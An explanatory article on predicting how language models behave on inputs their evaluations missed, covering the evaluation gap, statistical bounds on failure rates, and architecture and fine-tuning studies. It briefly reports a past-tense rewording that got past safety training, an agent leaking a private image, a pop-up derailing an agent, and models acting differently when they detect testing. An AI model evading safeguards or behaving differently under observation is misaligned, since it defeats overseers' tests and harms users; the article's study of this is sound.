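# Predicting how language models behave on instructions and tasks their evaluations did not cover

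## What it means to predict a model's behaviour beyond its evaluations

A language model learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text in reply to what a person types. Before releasing a model, developers evaluate it with sets of questions, trial tasks and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output. After release, people give it requests that the evaluations did not include. Predicting a model's behaviour beyond its evaluations means estimating how it will respond to those requests, using the evaluation results and what researchers know about how models generalise from their training to new inputs.

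### How a text predictor comes to follow instructions

Software first splits text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a word ending or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, developers feed the model enormous numbers of token sequences and adjust its weights (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at guessing tokens. This guessing task, called the pretraining objective, may be to predict the next token or to fill in tokens that the developers have masked.

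This stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of more carefully chosen data. It is called instruction fine-tuning when the data consists of many tasks phrased as instructions. After instruction fine-tuning, a person can type a task as a prompt (any input to the model), and the model will usually attempt it.

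Language models quite often succeed at tasks they were not trained on, given only a description of the task and no examples in the prompt. This is called zero-shot transfer. For example, a model might turn a tenancy agreement into a table of deadlines when asked, even though its fine-tuning data contained no such task.

Predicting a model's behaviour beyond its evaluations is hard because the inputs are missing from the tests, though some may have been common in training. This problem is easy to confuse with zero-shot transfer, which concerns tasks missing from training. The two are connected because transfer is why people can use a model for so many things its developer never tested.

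### What the tests leave out

Evaluation coverage is the share of the situations met in use that the tests before release represent. It only makes sense relative to the model's deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs the model receives once people use it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software testing, which typically aims to spread its checks evenly over everything a program could receive. Tests of an AI system can safely miss a billion strings that nobody will ever type, but missing a type of request that makes up 2% of traffic may be a serious problem.

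An input can fall outside a model's evaluations because its wording is new or because it asks for a new task. For example, an airline might evaluate a customer-service model on several thousand questions about refunds. A customer may then ask one of those questions in words that no tester used, or may ask for something the tests never included, such as a letter of complaint to the aviation regulator. Even new wording can change a model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

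A new context puts a familiar request in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, a customer might ask about a refund after forty messages about a family emergency, or attach a long forwarded email to the question. For agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as browsing or editing files, the surroundings include whatever appears on the screen. Bengio and colleagues report that a simple pop-up advertisement can derail an entire task.

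Finally, the airline may let the model issue refunds when previously it could only describe the policy. New tools or permissions like these don't change what the customer writes, but they make mistakes more harmful and make some mistakes possible for the first time. In one failure documented in the 2026 report, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. The four kinds of novelty overlap (a request in Yoruba could count as new wording or a new context), and real requests often combine several. Distinguishing them is still useful because a developer can test one thoroughly and not test another at all.

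Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. The gap comes partly from flaws in the tests. Multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often let a model find the right option by a shortcut, and some models may have trained on the questions later used to test them. But sound tests can also mislead. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. This made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies across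 more than 300,000 real interactions.

The warm-model study is stronger evidence because it compares models that scored similarly but behaved differently. Bengio and colleagues give no rate for the medical failures, so their finding shows that these failures happen but not how often. Their evidence also stops at December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the report's examples of what models cannot do are dated. The report's third complaint is less dated. People use models in too many different ways for test designers to anticipate every failure, and the range of uses grows as models become more capable.

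### Rates, instances and kinds of failure

"Predictable" has several senses, and a model can be predictable in one but not another. Rate prediction means forecasting how often a behaviour will occur over many inputs. For example, the airline expects one answer in 200 to misstate the refund rules. Instance prediction means forecasting what the model will do on one particular input, so the airline would need to say whether its answer to a given customer will be wrong.

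*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5% over a range of roads and weather. One does badly on winding roads, and a simple formula based only on how winding the road is predicts its failures well. Another has trouble with fog. For two more, the formula needs both variables. No simple formula captures the failures of the last two, which may have no pattern at all. A buyer who knew only the average could not tell the six apart, although with some of them a passenger could decide in advance which journeys to avoid.

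Knowing a model's exact success rate may help little in predicting single cases. If a model succeeds 70% of the time and nothing about the input indicates when, the best possible forecast is "70%" every time. Its average squared error (the Brier score, where 0 is perfect) is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Conversely, the engineers of the car with the fog problem can forecast any given trip, but not the car's failure rate in a new city until they know how foggy the city is.

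The sensible target for prediction is whether a model's output will be correct or safe, rather than its exact wording, since people often use these systems to get text they could not have written themselves. An assessor is a separate predictor trained to estimate this for a given input. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes earlier research that used a small model to predict whether a much larger one would succeed, and could reject almost half of the failures without running the larger model. An assessor that works on familiar data may not work on unfamiliar data, and *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for pairs of models and assessors, allows researchers to test both conditions. Predictability is not valuable by itself, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

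Predicting a model's behaviour also includes predicting what kinds of failure will occur. An airline might know its chatbot's overall error rate precisely and still not foresee that it would cite a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers, which is one of the failures Bengio and colleagues list. Li and colleagues measure this risk as the probability that, after $t$ tests, the next output contains a failure different in kind from every failure so far, much as a naturalist might estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to an unrecorded species. The developer decides what counts as "different in kind". One workable rule is that a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it.

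This probability can only fall as testing goes on, because each new failure is added to the record. Li and colleagues give a procedure for deciding when it is low enough to stop. The procedure bounds the chance of a new failure but does not predict what that failure will be. It also requires test inputs from the deployment distribution, or inputs that differ from it in a way the developer knows and can correct for.

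### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A capability test would not distinguish between two models that are equally able to write a convincing fraudulent email, even if one always refuses and the other writes one for anyone who asks.

The distinction matters for prediction because the two carry over to new tasks differently. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the difference, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that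 tendencies do not work like this. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a reckless model gets it wrong and so does an overcautious one. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta))$$

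Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ rescales the peak to 1. The tendency does no harm on that question when $\theta$ is between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$. These limits differ between tasks, so a degree of caution that was ideal throughout the tests can cause failures on other tasks, even though the model has not changed.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice. For twelve models, they built assessors from 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, then added ratings of the tendencies it calls for. They measured how well the assessors ranked successes above failures across six existing benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks the assessors had not been trained on, the extra ratings improved the score by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of the twelve models. On familiar benchmarks, the improvement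 was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero. Even 0.019 is small, and questions with right answers are very different from situations where a tendency to deceive or to exceed instructions would matter. Still, it is interesting that the tendency ratings helped mainly on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of a clean run that long would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

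$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

So the tests put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, present the same formula for small medical trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because nobody in the trial came to harm. When no test fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation and also raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. That question applies equally to AI, where a failure that no grader recognises is recorded as a success.

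Even taken at face value, 0.1% of a million requests a day is a thousand failures a day, which is why *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats the sheer scale of deployment as a problem of its own. The more basic limitation is that the bound holds only for inputs like those in the tests. Let $u$ be the share of use that is unlike them. The overall failure rate is then

$$r = (1-u)\,p_{\text{tested}} + u\,p_{\text{untested}}$$

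If $u$ is 2%, the tested part contributes at most 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.098%. The developer has no evidence about the untested part, so the only safe upper bound on $p_{\text{untested}}$ is 100%, and that part contributes up to 2%. The bound on the overall rate rises to about 2.1%, and roughly 95% of it comes from untested inputs. Running more tests of the same sort, to get 30,000 clean results instead of 3,000, only lowers the bound to 2.01%.

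Different tests help a lot. If the developer ran 100 tests inside the unfamiliar 2%, again without a failure, the overall bound would drop to about 0.19% (using 97.5% confidence for each part, so that both hold together at 95%). A random sample of 3,000 inputs from real use would be better still. It would include about 60 unfamiliar ones, and if none of the 3,000 produced a failure, the original 0.1% bound would apply to all use. But before release there is no real use of the new model to sample, people's requests change over time, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

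The 2.1% is an upper bound that assumes the model fails on every unfamiliar input, which nobody seriously expects of a good model. If there were grounds for believing that its failure rate on unfamiliar inputs is at most ten times the upper bound from tests on familiar ones, the overall bound would be about 0.12%. Justifying that factor of ten requires knowledge of how behaviour transfers from familiar to unfamiliar inputs, which no number of tests on familiar inputs can provide.

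### Does stronger transfer help or hurt prediction?

Models have become much better at carrying out instructions they never trained on, but it is not obvious whether this makes their behaviour on untested inputs easier or harder to predict.

Broad transfer might make prediction easier. It may mean that one consistent rule, such as "do what the instruction asks, within these limits", governs the model's behaviour on both familiar and new inputs. Tests that identify the rule would then help predict behaviour on requests very different from those in the test set.

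Broad transfer might also make prediction harder, because the model may act competently in many more situations that nobody has checked, where a weaker model would have produced something useless and fairly harmless. We can know that a model is able to carry out a task without knowing what it tends to do along the way, and people will give it more such tasks as it improves.

The same model can follow a consistent rule, which would lower $p_{\text{untested}}$, and have wider competence, which would raise $u$. The risk that the tests missed is the product of $p_{\text{untested}}$ and $u$.

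## How architecture and pretraining objective affect performance on unseen tasks

A language model's pretraining objective and its architecture, which determines how information passes between tokens, both affect how well the model handles tasks that its training did not include. The design that performs best as a base model may not perform best after instruction fine-tuning, so developers who plan to fine-tune can pick the wrong design if they test only base models.

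### Which tokens can attend to which

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers using those of other tokens, which the token is said to attend to. Transformer architectures differ in which tokens each token can attend to.

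Suppose a user types "Translate into French: the bank of the river". The right answer is "la rive". The word "river" matters because a bank that holds money is "une banque".

In a causal decoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the model is asked to translate a sentence in which "bank" comes before "river", the representation of "bank" contains no information from "river" and has to leave both meanings of "bank" open. The model can still translate the sentence correctly, because the answer's tokens come after the whole instruction and can attend to all of it, but those tokens have a weaker representation of the instruction to work from.

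A non-causal decoder (or prefix decoder) has the same layers as a causal decoder but lets the tokens of the instruction attend to each other in both directions, so "bank" can draw on "river" even if "river" comes later. Each token of the answer still attends only backwards, because the later tokens do not exist yet when the model generates it.

An encoder-decoder has two stacks of layers, each with its own weights. The encoder processes the instruction, and each instruction token attends to the tokens before and after it. The decoder generates the answer. Each answer token attends to the earlier answer tokens and, through an extra step called cross-attention, to the encoder's output for the whole instruction.

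| Design | Can "bank" attend to "river"? | Can the answer attend to the whole instruction? | Same weights for instruction and answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-causal decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder-decoder | Yes | Yes, by cross-attention | No |

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, also describes encoder-only models such as BERT. These models are useful for sorting and searching text but do not generate it, so researchers rarely test how well they follow new instructions.

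### What each objective trains a model to predict

In full language modelling, the model predicts every token from the ones before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, training reduces the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ means everything before token $t$. The model learns from 100% of the tokens it processes.

Prefix language modelling splits each text at a random point. The model attends to the first part in both directions and predicts the rest. It cannot learn to predict the first part, because tokens there can attend to the tokens it would have to predict. On average, it is trained to predict about 50% of the tokens.

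Masked language modelling removes short spans from the text and puts a marker in each gap. The model then outputs each marker followed by the missing tokens. In the best-known comparison of these objectives, the researchers removed 15% of each text in spans averaging three tokens, which gave about 512 input tokens and 114 target tokens per sequence. The model therefore learned from about 18% of the tokens. (The share is above 15% because the markers count as targets too.)

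These percentages matter when developers hold computation fixed. Over 168 billion tokens of text, full language modelling gives the model 168 billion predictions to learn from, prefix language modelling about 84 billion, and masked language modelling about 30 billion.

### The 2022 experiment

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) remains the starting point for this question. It compares six models pretrained on 168 billion tokens of web text: a causal decoder with the full language modeling objective, a non-causal decoder and an encoder-decoder with the prefix language modeling objective, and one of each architecture with the masked language modeling objective.

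The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, so that both used about the same computation per token. A decoder runs every token through all of its layers, while an encoder-decoder runs each token through only one of its two stacks, so each stack has to be about as large as an entire decoder.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 13 billion tokens from the training set of T0, an earlier model whose developers had rewritten existing datasets as instructions. They tested the models zero-shot on 30 tasks in two overlapping collections. The collection from EleutherAI, a research group, has one prompt per task. The T0 collection has 11 datasets with several prompts per task, and they took the median score across prompts. The scores below are average accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of numbers are for the base models.

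| Architecture and objective | EleutherAI, base | T0, base | EleutherAI, fine-tuned | T0, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, full | 44.2 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Non-causal decoder, prefix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder, prefix | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder, masked | – | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder, masked | – | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, masked | – | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |
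| Chance | 32.9 | 41.7 | 32.9 | 41.7 |

Among the base models, the causal decoder scored highest on the EleutherAI tasks, followed closely by the non-causal decoder. On the T0 tasks, even the best base model scored less than a point above chance, so those results can't be used to rank the base models. After fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder trained on masked text scored highest on both collections.

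Fine-tuning greatly improved the ranking of the encoder-decoder trained on masked text, but not that of the encoder-decoder trained with the prefix objective, which came last both before and after. Wang and colleagues left the masked models out of their main base-model comparison because those models did so badly. Halfway through pretraining, the masked encoder-decoder scored 34.6 on the EleutherAI tasks, the lowest of the six models and barely above chance, while the causal decoder with the full objective scored 42.4. After fine-tuning, those same halfway versions both scored 49.0, and on the T0 tasks the masked encoder-decoder was ahead by 56.5 to 49.9.

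The final ranking is better supported on the T0 tasks than on the EleutherAI tasks. The top model has a substantial lead of 5.4 points over the next best model on the T0 tasks, but it leads the ordinary causal decoder by only 0.9 points on the EleutherAI tasks. Only one model was pretrained for each pairing of architecture and objective, so a second run might reverse the order of those two. Three of the EleutherAI datasets were also in the fine-tuning data, so they do not test transfer to held-out tasks.

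### How prompts and tasks affect the ranking

The two collections share many datasets but no prompts. EleutherAI's prompts for these datasets came from the paper that introduced GPT-3, a causal decoder, and GPT-3's developers had tuned them by hand to maximize its performance. These prompts usually present the task as text for the model to continue, without explaining it. The T0 prompts came from volunteers who aimed for variety and natural wording, without regard to how well any model performed.

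On every task, the EleutherAI prompt beat the average T0 prompt for all the models, and the difference was largest for causal decoders without instruction fine-tuning. So the near-chance scores of base models on the T0 tasks are partly due to the prompts. Those scores may still be more realistic than the ones from the EleutherAI prompt, since someone with a new request has no tuned prompt and will probably just describe what they want.

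To separate the effects of prompts and tasks, Wang and colleagues used EleutherAI's prompts throughout and divided the tasks by whether they also appear in the T0 collection. The encoder-decoder still did relatively well on the tasks that do. The causal decoder's scores rose sharply on those that don't, and much of the difference came from a single task, LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, almost exactly what full language modelling trains a model to do. The ranking of designs therefore depends partly on which tasks the testers include. Wang and colleagues' general findings mostly held over wide mixtures of tasks, which is reassuring for averages but doesn't help predict performance on one new task.

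### Why fine-tuning might change the order

The masked models most likely started poorly because pretraining gave them no practice at continuing a text. They learned to output markers and fragments, while a zero-shot prompt requires a continuation. Some early results support this. An encoder-decoder trained on 38 billion tokens with the masked objective and then 4 billion tokens of continuation scored 38.6 on the EleutherAI tasks. The model with 84 billion tokens of masked training alone scored 34.6, and one with 84 billion tokens of the prefix objective scored 39.6. The brief continuation training closed most of that gap, so the low score was a poor measure of what the model had learned from masked training.

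This explains why masked models catch up after fine-tuning but not why one of them ends up ahead. The usual explanation for the lead is that filling a gap requires information from both sides, which trains a model to represent its whole input well. If so, the masked objective should help only when input tokens can attend in both directions, and the results roughly fit this. With fine-tuned models on the T0 tasks, replacing the prefix objective with the masked one added 14.8 points for the encoder-decoder and 1.2 for the non-causal decoder. Replacing the full objective with the masked one lowered the causal decoder's score by 1.1 points. The 14.8-point gain is hard to interpret because it is due as much to the prefix-trained encoder-decoder's very weak result as to the masked one's strong result.

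### Was it just the extra parameters?

The winning model in the 2022 experiment had more than twice as many parameters as the decoders. Matching the models on computation was reasonable, but extra parameters give a model more room to store what it learns, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of having an encoder.

Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed the objection three years later. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, compared an encoder-decoder they named RedLLM with a causal decoder at five sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. At each size the two had roughly the same number of parameters in total. Both went through 1.6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, nearly ten times as much as in 2022, and then instruction fine-tuning on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks. These are the average zero-shot scores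 over their test tasks:

| Parameters | Encoder-decoder, base | Causal decoder, base | Encoder-decoder, fine-tuned | Causal decoder, fine-tuned | Causal decoder fine-tuned with two-way input attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 18.1 | 21.1 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| 1B | 18.8 | 24.4 | 48.6 | 43.7 | 50.1 |
| 2B | 19.4 | 26.3 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 4B | 19.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B | 20.0 | 31.1 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

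Before fine-tuning, the encoder-decoders scored far below the causal decoders and improved little with size. Going from 150 million to 8 billion parameters added 2 points to their score, compared with 10 for the causal decoders. After fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder was ahead at four of the five sizes, so extra parameters cannot fully explain why encoder-decoders do well at this stage. If anything, the comparison favoured the causal decoder, which at equal size used about twice the computation and was trained on twice as many target tokens.

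The objection still has some force. At 8 billion parameters the encoder-decoder's lead was 1.4 points, much smaller than the gap on the T0 tasks in 2022, and at 2 billion the causal decoder won by 3.7. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also used the prefix objective, which had produced the worst encoder-decoder in 2022, instead of the recipe that won then. It is unclear why the prefix objective did so much better this time, because they also had far more data, newer components and a larger fine-tuning set, and no experiment separates the effects of these changes.

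"Zero-shot" is also a weaker condition in this study than in the previous one, because it means only that the prompts contained no examples. FLAN includes training data for some test tasks, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another). The fine-tuned scores therefore reflect both transfer to new tasks and performance on tasks the models had trained on.

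The last column of the table gives results for a causal decoder that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues changed during fine-tuning, letting the input tokens attend to each other in both directions. This raised its zero-shot score by between 2.3 and 6.4 points and put it ahead of the encoder-decoder at every size, so attention in both directions over the instruction may matter more than a separate encoder. But when Wang and colleagues tried the same change in 2022, it made no meaningful difference (52.0 with it and 52.1 without it on the T0 tasks). They fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, while Zhang, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned for 190,000. Perhaps a model needs long fine-tuning to make use of attention it did not have in pretraining, but nobody has tested this.

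Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also measured how fast the models' loss on ordinary text fell as the models grew. The causal decoder and the encoder-decoder improved at similar rates. The causal decoder predicted text better with equal parameters, but their losses were nearly the same with equal compute. When comparing the best loss each design could reach with a given amount of compute, the causal decoder's was lower in almost every case, and its advantage grew with more compute. This is a good reason to choose the causal decoder when pretraining uses most of the compute, but the encoder-decoder needed less compute at inference.

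The 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder and the 4-billion-parameter causal decoder had similar loss on text. As base models, the encoder-decoder scored 20.0 and the decoder scored 28.1. After fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder scored higher, at 59.7 compared with 54.6. A developer could not have predicted from their loss or their zero-shot scores as base models which would be better at following instructions.

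### Converting one design into another

A developer can convert a causal decoder into a non-causal one, or the reverse, and continue pretraining with a new objective, because the two have the same weights and differ only in which tokens each position can attend to.

Wang and colleagues tested converting trained models in both directions. A non-causal decoder pretrained to fill in masked text needed 105 billion more tokens to predict text as well as a causal decoder trained from scratch on 168 billion, about a third fewer. The reduction was larger in the opposite direction, where a causal decoder learned to fill in masked text with 30% of the tokens that a non-causal decoder trained from scratch needed.

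The second conversion also improved transfer. Wang and colleagues trained one causal decoder for a further 51 billion tokens as a non-causal decoder on masked text, and gave another the same amount of ordinary training. After identical fine-tuning, the converted model scored 54.9 on the T0 tasks and the other scored 52.1. Despite its extra pretraining, the converted model was still 5.7 points behind the masked encoder-decoder. Wang and colleagues also tried to turn an encoder-decoder into a causal decoder by leaving the encoder's input empty, but this did worse than starting from scratch, and they stopped it early.

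Converting a decoder into an encoder-decoder works better. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, copied the weights of Gemma 2, Google's causal decoder family, into both halves of an encoder-decoder and continued pretraining for up to 2 trillion tokens. On benchmarks for base models, the larger converted model scored 63.1, compared with 61.7 for the original. After both models were fine-tuned on instructions and trained further on human preferences, the converted model scored 64.5 and the original 59.6. The smaller converted model scored 1.8 points higher than its original before this additional training and 7.1 points higher after it. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the same pattern for conversions of the newer Gemma 3 models.

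These gains are not purely due to architecture, because the converted models also have twice the parameters, as in 2022, and have had additional pretraining. But the advantage does grow after fine-tuning in models that began as causal decoders and inherited most of their knowledge from them.

However, conversion may not remove all traces of the original training. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoder-only and decoder-only models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe. They then continued training each model with the other's objective, using 50 billion tokens for most sizes. The converted models generally still did worse than models trained with that objective from the start. At 1 billion parameters, the original decoder scored 32.0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the decoder made from an encoder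 scored 18.9. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the original decoder scored 27.0 and the converted one 37.0. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have quite different strengths because they were first trained with different objectives, and anyone predicting their behaviour would need to know their training history.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion is the main current alternative to autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right. In the most common kind, masked diffusion, training hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts from a row of masks and fills in several positions at a time, which can be much faster than autoregressive generation. Masked diffusion is closely related to masked language modelling, but it can produce whole texts.

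In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained an autoregressive model and three kinds of diffusion model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 2.1 trillion tokens. The autoregressive model scored highest on all six zero-shot benchmarks. It led the best diffusion model by 19 points on easy science questions (72.7 against 53.4) but by only 1.2 points on a reading comprehension test.

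They then fine-tuned all four on about 385,000 maths problems and tested them on GSM8K. Duo, a diffusion model, now came first with 65.8, ahead of the autoregressive model's 62.9. The other two diffusion models scored lower than the autoregressive model, at 58.8 and 33.4. Duo's training replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, so the model can revise words it has already written. This change in ranking resembles the one in 2022, but it is weaker evidence about unseen tasks because the fine-tuning problems were the same kind as those in the test.

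In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues reported a much larger set of experiments in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 small models to measure how much more computation masked diffusion needs to predict text as well as an autoregressive model. A standard masked diffusion model needed 17.8 times as much under the traditional score, which averages over random orders of filling in the tokens. No one uses random orders in practice, and when they scored the same models in the order used to generate text, the figure dropped to 12.8.

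Two design changes further reduced the computation that diffusion models need relative to autoregressive models. The first was to generate text in blocks from left to right, using diffusion only inside each block. The second was to use an encoder-decoder, in which the encoder processes the finished text and the decoder fills in the current block. The encoder-decoder needed 7.8 times the computation of an autoregressive model with blocks of 32 tokens, but only 3.0 times with blocks of 4 tokens. Part of this improvement comes from smaller blocks making the model more like an ordinary left-to-right generator.

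Zero-shot accuracy on eight benchmarks followed nearly the same order, with the autoregressive model first, then the encoder-decoders, then the decoder-only block model, and standard masked diffusion last. Wang, He and colleagues tested only base models, and the earlier experiments give good reason to doubt that the ranking would hold after instruction fine-tuning.

### What the leading models use

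Most widely used models are causal decoders, which generate text autoregressively. *From Tokens To Agents* describes them as having largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose work, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues list Llama, Gemma and Mistral as examples. The evidence is less direct for the strongest commercial models because, as Weller and colleagues point out, much of the detail is now unpublished. Even diffusion models often start from causal decoders. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes converting a 100-billion-parameter causal decoder into a diffusion model by gradually enlarging the blocks it fills in, and *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) lists several similar conversions.

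The popularity of causal decoders is weak evidence that they transfer best to new tasks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute it mostly to the success of the GPT models rather than to any failure of encoder-decoders. Causal decoders are also practical, because they pretrain efficiently at large budgets and handle every kind of text with a single simple design. Wang and colleagues warned in 2022 that the encoder-decoder that performed best on their tasks might be unsuitable for a lot of open-ended writing.

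Architecture now seems to matter less than how developers scale and fine-tune a model. In Google DeepMind's comparison, fine-tuning raised the largest causal decoder's zero-shot score by 27 points, and going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the fine-tuned score by almost 15 points. Replacing that 8-billion-parameter decoder with an encoder-decoder added 1.4 points.

### Average accuracy and predictability

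Nearly all of these results are average accuracies. Wang and colleagues also reported the spread across prompts on the T0 tasks, which gives some idea of how much wording matters. Two models can have similar averages but fail on different tasks. The larger Gemma 2 decoder beat its converted version by 4.1 points on a set of hard science questions and lost to it by 4.4 on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, though their overall averages as base models were only 1.4 points apart.

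The pretraining objective and attention pattern can affect a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Weller and colleagues asked their paired encoders and decoders, which were trained on identical data, to fill in pronouns in sentences about people's occupations. The encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained two very small models on simple stories and generated 1,000 samples. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its stories with the same word, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. The autoregressive model's openings are therefore easier to predict, but this doesn't help forecast whether it will get an unfamiliar task right.

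To find out which design is more predictable, researchers would need to record which individual inputs each model fails on and test whether an assessor could have picked them out beforehand. None of these studies did so. They show only which designs score better on average after a given kind of training.

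## How training on many tasks teaches models to follow new instructions

Instruction fine-tuning seems to matter more than architecture for performance on new tasks. Developers collect tasks that already have answers, phrase them as instructions, train the model to give the answers, and then test it on tasks they left out of training. It is less clear what the model learns from this, which matters for prediction because a general habit of following instructions should carry over to new requests more reliably than a collection of tricks for familiar ones.

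### Turning datasets into instructions

The training data usually comes from datasets that researchers built for other purposes, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model called FLAN on 62 such datasets. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension.

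The next step is to write templates, which are instructions with blanks that software fills in from each item of a dataset. Suppose an item consists of a premise ("The museum closes at five on Sundays"), a hypothesis ("Visitors can enter the museum at seven on Sunday evening") and the label "contradiction". The task, known as natural language inference, is to judge whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Different templates turn this one item into different training examples:

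| Instruction | Target answer |
|---|---|
| If "The museum closes at five on Sundays" is true, is it also true that "Visitors can enter the museum at seven on Sunday evening"? | No |
| A notice reads: "The museum closes at five on Sundays." A friend says you can get in at seven on Sunday evening. Does the notice support your friend, contradict your friend or leave the matter open? | Contradict |
| Write a sentence that contradicts this one: "The museum closes at five on Sundays." | Visitors can enter the museum at seven on Sunday evening. |

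The yes-or-no wording follows a template from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced T0. The request to write a contradicting sentence reverses the task, so the hypothesis becomes the answer. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task in this way.

Developers then mix the datasets. Some are a hundred times larger than others, so if they were simply shuffled together, most of the training examples would come from a few of them. Wei and colleagues sampled datasets in proportion to their size but counted any dataset with more than 3,000 examples as if it had 3,000. A dataset of 30,000 examples was therefore sampled as often as one of 3,000 and three times as often as one of 1,000.

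Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights much as pretraining does, except that usually only the answer counts towards the loss. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss as

$$-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \log p(r_{i,j}\mid P_i,\, r_{i,<j})}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

where $P_i$ is the prompt in example $i$, $r_{i,j}$ is the $j$th token of its answer, and $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in that answer. In the yes-or-no version of the museum example, the model reads some thirty tokens and learns from predicting one.

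Training on answers alone may waste information. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets, with 35 combinations of weights on prompt and answer tokens. Training on answers alone was never the best combination for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best one beat it by 6.55% on average. Never ranking first is weak evidence by itself, because if all 35 combinations were equally good and differed only by luck, any given one would still miss first place all 15 times with a probability of about 65%. But six of the gains were above 10%, which is harder to attribute to luck.

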